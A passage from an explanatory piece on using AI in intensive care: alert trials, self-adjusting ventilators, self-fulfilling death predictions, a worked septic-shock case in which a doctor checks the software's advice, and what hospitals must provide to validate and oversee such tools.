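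*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) evaluated CONCERN, a warning system that learns from nurses' documentation. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to such a system or usual care. In the units with the system, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Journal Watch also reports mixed results for warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests. Nurses' notes may include information missing from those measurements, such as that a nurse has started checking a patient more often because something seems wrong.

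In another randomised trial, 39 doctors received warnings when AI analysis of a patient's electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) indicated high risk. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports significantly fewer deaths within 90 days among 15,965 patients.

All these trials, including SCREEN, tested a warning together with people's response to it. SCREEN's rule was so simple that sophisticated prediction can hardly explain any benefit. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers could give every ward the same response team and the same number of extra visits, then choose which patients to visit using the model on half the wards and a simple score on the others. A hospital that buys the software without providing staff to respond should not expect results like those in the trials.

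In the septic-shock case, the trials support paying attention to a well-tested alert. An alert leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, so the trials don't support the norepinephrine recommendation.

### Ventilators that adjust themselves

In closed-loop ventilation, the ventilator monitors the patient and changes its own settings. It may use an oximeter reading to adjust the oxygen supply, or the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath to adjust the size and rate of breaths. This is close to what the doctor in Bienefeld and colleagues' study thought too dangerous, because software changes a treatment without anyone's approval.

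There are good reasons to let a machine adjust treatment automatically. Each adjustment is small, the result appears quickly, and the machine can correct itself. Asking a nurse to approve every change would remove most of the benefit and train the nurse to approve changes without checking them. Human control works better when a clinician sets the target and the permitted range, staff respond to alarms, and someone on the unit can switch to manual settings at any hour.

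Automatic oxygen control fails if the oximeter is wrong. A patient with darker skin may have a true oxygen saturation of 88 percent while the oximeter reads 92. A ventilator with a target of 92 would leave the oxygen unchanged, or lower it if the reading rose, without sounding an alarm. Staff would need an arterial sample to find the error, and should take one before leaving such a patient on automatic control.

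How the developer chose the adjustments also matters. Some controllers follow rules written by engineers and doctors. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Bose, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes others that use reinforcement learning to balance oxygen supply against lung injury. If such a system learned from past records, it can inherit confounding by indication, just as the AI Clinician can. Keeping oxygen within its target range doesn't prove that more patients survive, so a hospital should ask for trials that measured survival or time on the ventilator.

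### Predictions of death that make themselves true

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop life support. A prediction that a patient will die can influence that decision and so help cause the death.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90 percent risk of dying. With continued treatment, only 70 of them would die, so the model overestimates their risk. The doctors trust it and withdraw treatment from 80 of the patients, who all die. Of the other 20, 14 die despite treatment.

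| | Treatment continued for all 100 | Treatment withdrawn from 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths | 90 | 90 |
| Actual deaths | 70 | 94 |
| Survivors | 30 | 6 |
| How the model appears | Too pessimistic | Slightly too optimistic |

Twenty-four patients died who would otherwise have lived, and their recorded deaths make the model's predictions look accurate. If the developer retrains the model on those records, it will predict even higher risks for similar patients, and doctors may withdraw treatment sooner.

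The problem can be present in the training data before anyone uses the model. If doctors have long believed that a certain kind of brain injury is hopeless and have withdrawn treatment early, almost no patients with that injury in the data will have survived. A new model trained on that data will predict that such patients will die, which will seem to confirm the belief. Testing the model on another hospital's records won't reveal the mistake if doctors there also withdrew treatment early.

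Researchers can reduce the distortion by recording which deaths followed withdrawal of treatment, hiding the model's predictions from the treating team during testing, and studying units that continue treatment for a set period. Excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn, as the AI Clinician's developers did, removes those deaths but leaves a group the doctors considered more likely to survive. SCREEN excluded 3.7 percent of admissions because there was no commitment to full life support, which kept some of these decisions from affecting its death rates.

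Families and clinicians still have to decide when to stop treatment. A nurse in Bienefeld and colleagues' study hoped that AI could make these decisions "more ethical, objective, comprehensible" by showing a patient's likely outcome. A prediction could help if researchers had tested it on patients whose treatment continued. But a decision to withdraw treatment also depends on what the patient would accept, and a model trained on survival has no information about that. When the outlook is uncertain, the team can agree with the family to continue full treatment for a few days and then reassess the patient's response. Withdrawal can also be right without any prediction, for example if the patient had clearly refused long-term ventilation.

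A prediction of death can also become self-fulfilling in triage, when it leads staff to refuse a patient an intensive care bed and she then dies. This is harder to avoid in triage because keeping one patient in the last bed may harm another. A predicted risk of death also doesn't show who would benefit most from the bed, so a senior doctor has to judge that, under rules the hospital has published in advance.

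### The septic-shock case when the doctor follows the advice

The woman's mean arterial pressure is 56, and the AI recommendation is to start norepinephrine now and give much less fluid. Her doctor asks a nurse to prepare the drug while he examines her, so that checking causes little delay whichever treatment he chooses.

The clinician examines the patient first. The monitor confirms her blood pressure, and her legs are cold and mottled. An ultrasound scan shows that her heart is already well filled. When the nurse raises the patient's legs, the amount of blood her heart pumps barely changes, so more fluid is unlikely to help much.

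Next he checks the data the software used. The blood pressure reading is two minutes old. The software and his own plan both used a fluid total of one litre, but the ambulance crew's paper sheet shows another litre that nobody entered. The patient has therefore had two litres, close to the 2.1 litres the guideline suggests for her weight.

He then asks whether she resembles the patients whose records the developers used. Those patients were adults with sepsis in intensive care, and she is an adult with pneumonia and septic shock. Nothing in her history puts her outside that group. The recommendation is therefore relevant to her, but it is still weak evidence because it comes from past records.

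The harms of norepinephrine are also easier to reverse than those of fluid. He can turn the drug down within seconds, and its effect fades within minutes, although a dangerous heart rhythm could do lasting harm before then. He can't easily remove a litre of fluid that has leaked into her lungs. Waiting for more information would leave her organs short of blood.

He starts norepinephrine through a secure line, aims for a pressure of 65 and gives no further large volume of fluid. He will look again in 15 minutes, or sooner if her heart rhythm changes. His note reads:

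> 14:10. The software (version 3.2) advised norepinephrine now and minimal fluid. The pressure on the monitor is 56. The software counted 1 litre of fluid, but the true total is 2 litres. The heart is well filled, and there was no response to a leg raise. I am starting norepinephrine with a target pressure of 65 and will review at 14:25.

The clinician follows the software's advice, but his own reasons would justify the decision without it. The recommendation is reasonable even though the software based it on a fluid total that was missing a litre. He also reports the missing litre as a fault, because the same error could lead to a dangerous recommendation for the next patient.

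### The same case when he rejects it

Now suppose the ambulance crew gave her nothing, so the recorded litre is the true total. The pressure of 56 is still correct. This time the ultrasound shows a poorly filled heart, and raising her legs makes it pump more blood. Her lungs show little sign of excess fluid.

The nurse phones the husband, who says that his wife had been vomiting for three days and has had episodes of a fast, irregular heartbeat. Neither fact is in the record. The vomiting makes it more likely that she needs fluid, and the irregular heartbeat increases the risk from norepinephrine. She may also differ from the patients whose data the recommendation is based on in a way that the tool's inputs could not capture.

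He still has to consider what happens if he is wrong. Too much fluid could make her breathing worse, and a long delay in starting the vasopressor could damage her kidneys or brain. He therefore gives 500 millilitres over 15 minutes instead of the whole litre, keeps the norepinephrine ready, and decides in advance what would make him use it.

> 14:10. The software (version 3.2) advised starting norepinephrine now and giving minimal fluid. We did not follow this because the patient has had 3 days of vomiting and has a history of irregular heartbeat, neither of which is in the record. The heart is poorly filled and responds to a leg raise. We are giving 500 ml of fluid. We will start norepinephrine at 14:25 if blood pressure is below 65, or sooner if it falls.

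At 14:25 her pressure is 61, and he starts the drug. Her heart is now better filled, and she may need a lower dose than she would have 15 minutes earlier, so his decision to start it now doesn't show that the software was right all along. Nobody can observe what the other treatment would have done, so even a good recovery wouldn't prove that he was right to wait.

In both versions, the note records the advice, the inputs he checked, his reasons and the time of the next review. It takes about a minute to write. If he has no time during the emergency, he should write it as soon as she is stable and mark it as written later. A note containing only "AI advice considered" would not help the next doctor, who needs to know which facts would change the plan.

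### What to tell her husband

When the husband arrives, he first needs to hear how ill his wife is, what the team is doing and what may happen in the next few hours. The doctor can then explain the software's part in plain words. In the first version, he might say, "A computer program suggested starting this drug early. I examined her, found that more fluid was unlikely to help, and agreed. We don't know for certain which approach is better, so we're checking her every few minutes."

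In the second version, he doesn't have to open the conversation with advice he rejected. He should answer honestly if asked about it, and raise it himself if it becomes relevant to a complication. In either version he should ask what matters most to her, since the answer will affect later decisions about how long to continue life support.

If a death prediction comes up in those later conversations, the doctor should explain that it reflects what happened to past patients, some of whom may have died because their treatment stopped. Saying "The computer gives her a 10 percent chance" would make the figure sound more certain than it is. Both groups in Bienefeld and colleagues' study wanted people, not AI, to talk with patients. That preference makes sense here because the husband may ask whether the doctor believes the number, and he deserves an answer from someone who has examined his wife.

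If norepinephrine causes a dangerous heart rhythm, the doctor owes the husband a prompt explanation. The doctor should separate what he knows from what the hospital still has to investigate, and name someone who will report back. Blaming the software before it has been checked could mislead the husband as much as not mentioning it.

### What the hospital must supply

Before the doctor needs the software, the hospital has to find out whether it works on its own patients.

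Local validation can start with the method SCREEN used on its comparison wards. The hospital runs the tool without showing clinicians its outputs, records them and compares them with what happened. For an alert, the hospital can count true alerts, false alerts and missed cases. For a treatment recommender, this silent test can reveal late data, impossible doses and how often the advice differs from doctors' decisions, but finding out which treatment was better requires a trial.

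A small hospital may have too few patients to evaluate a tool well on its own. The FDA clearance study had 233 sepsis cases, and its estimate of sensitivity was uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. With 50 cases, the uncertainty would be about 11 points. Several hospitals could pool their results if they use the same version of the tool and the same definition of sepsis. The hospital should also check how the tool performs in groups that the developer didn't test. The FDA summary lists several for the TREWS-based device, including maternity patients and anyone who had surgery in the past 90 minutes.

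Monitoring has to continue once the tool is in use, particularly after a software update or a change in the kinds of patients the unit treats. The developer of the TREWS-based device has a plan to track its performance, investigate any decline and inform users. A hospital should ask to see the developer's results, but it also needs to monitor the tool itself, because a problem with one hospital's data feed may not appear in a national average.

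An alert's accuracy can be harder to measure when staff act on it successfully. If a nurse responds to an alert in time to prevent a cardiac arrest, the alert looks false in the records because the patient had no arrest. A model retrained on those records could underestimate the risk to similar patients. So the hospital has to record what staff did after each alert, and track deaths, complications and unnecessary treatment as well as accuracy. Given the results of the SCREEN trial, a hospital with a sepsis alert should also count *C. difficile* infections and patients who newly need dialysis.

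Staff need a quick way to report a fault from the bedside, and someone has to read the reports. Bose and colleagues point out that harm after a failed sepsis alert might come from the model, incomplete records, a slow clinical response or unsuitable deployment. An investigator can distinguish these causes only if the system has recorded the inputs, the output, the software version and when staff saw and responded to the alert. The person who reported the fault should hear what the investigator found, or staff will soon stop reporting.

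Finally, someone on duty at any hour must have the authority to switch the tool off. If the senior nurse learns at three in the morning that blood pressure readings are arriving 20 minutes late, she should be able to suspend the tool without waiting for a committee or the vendor. The unit should rehearse working without it, and if the tool adjusts a ventilator, staff must be able to take over the settings immediately. The hospital should also decide in advance what would trigger a suspension, such as a run of missed cases or an untested update, and who must approve switching the tool back on.
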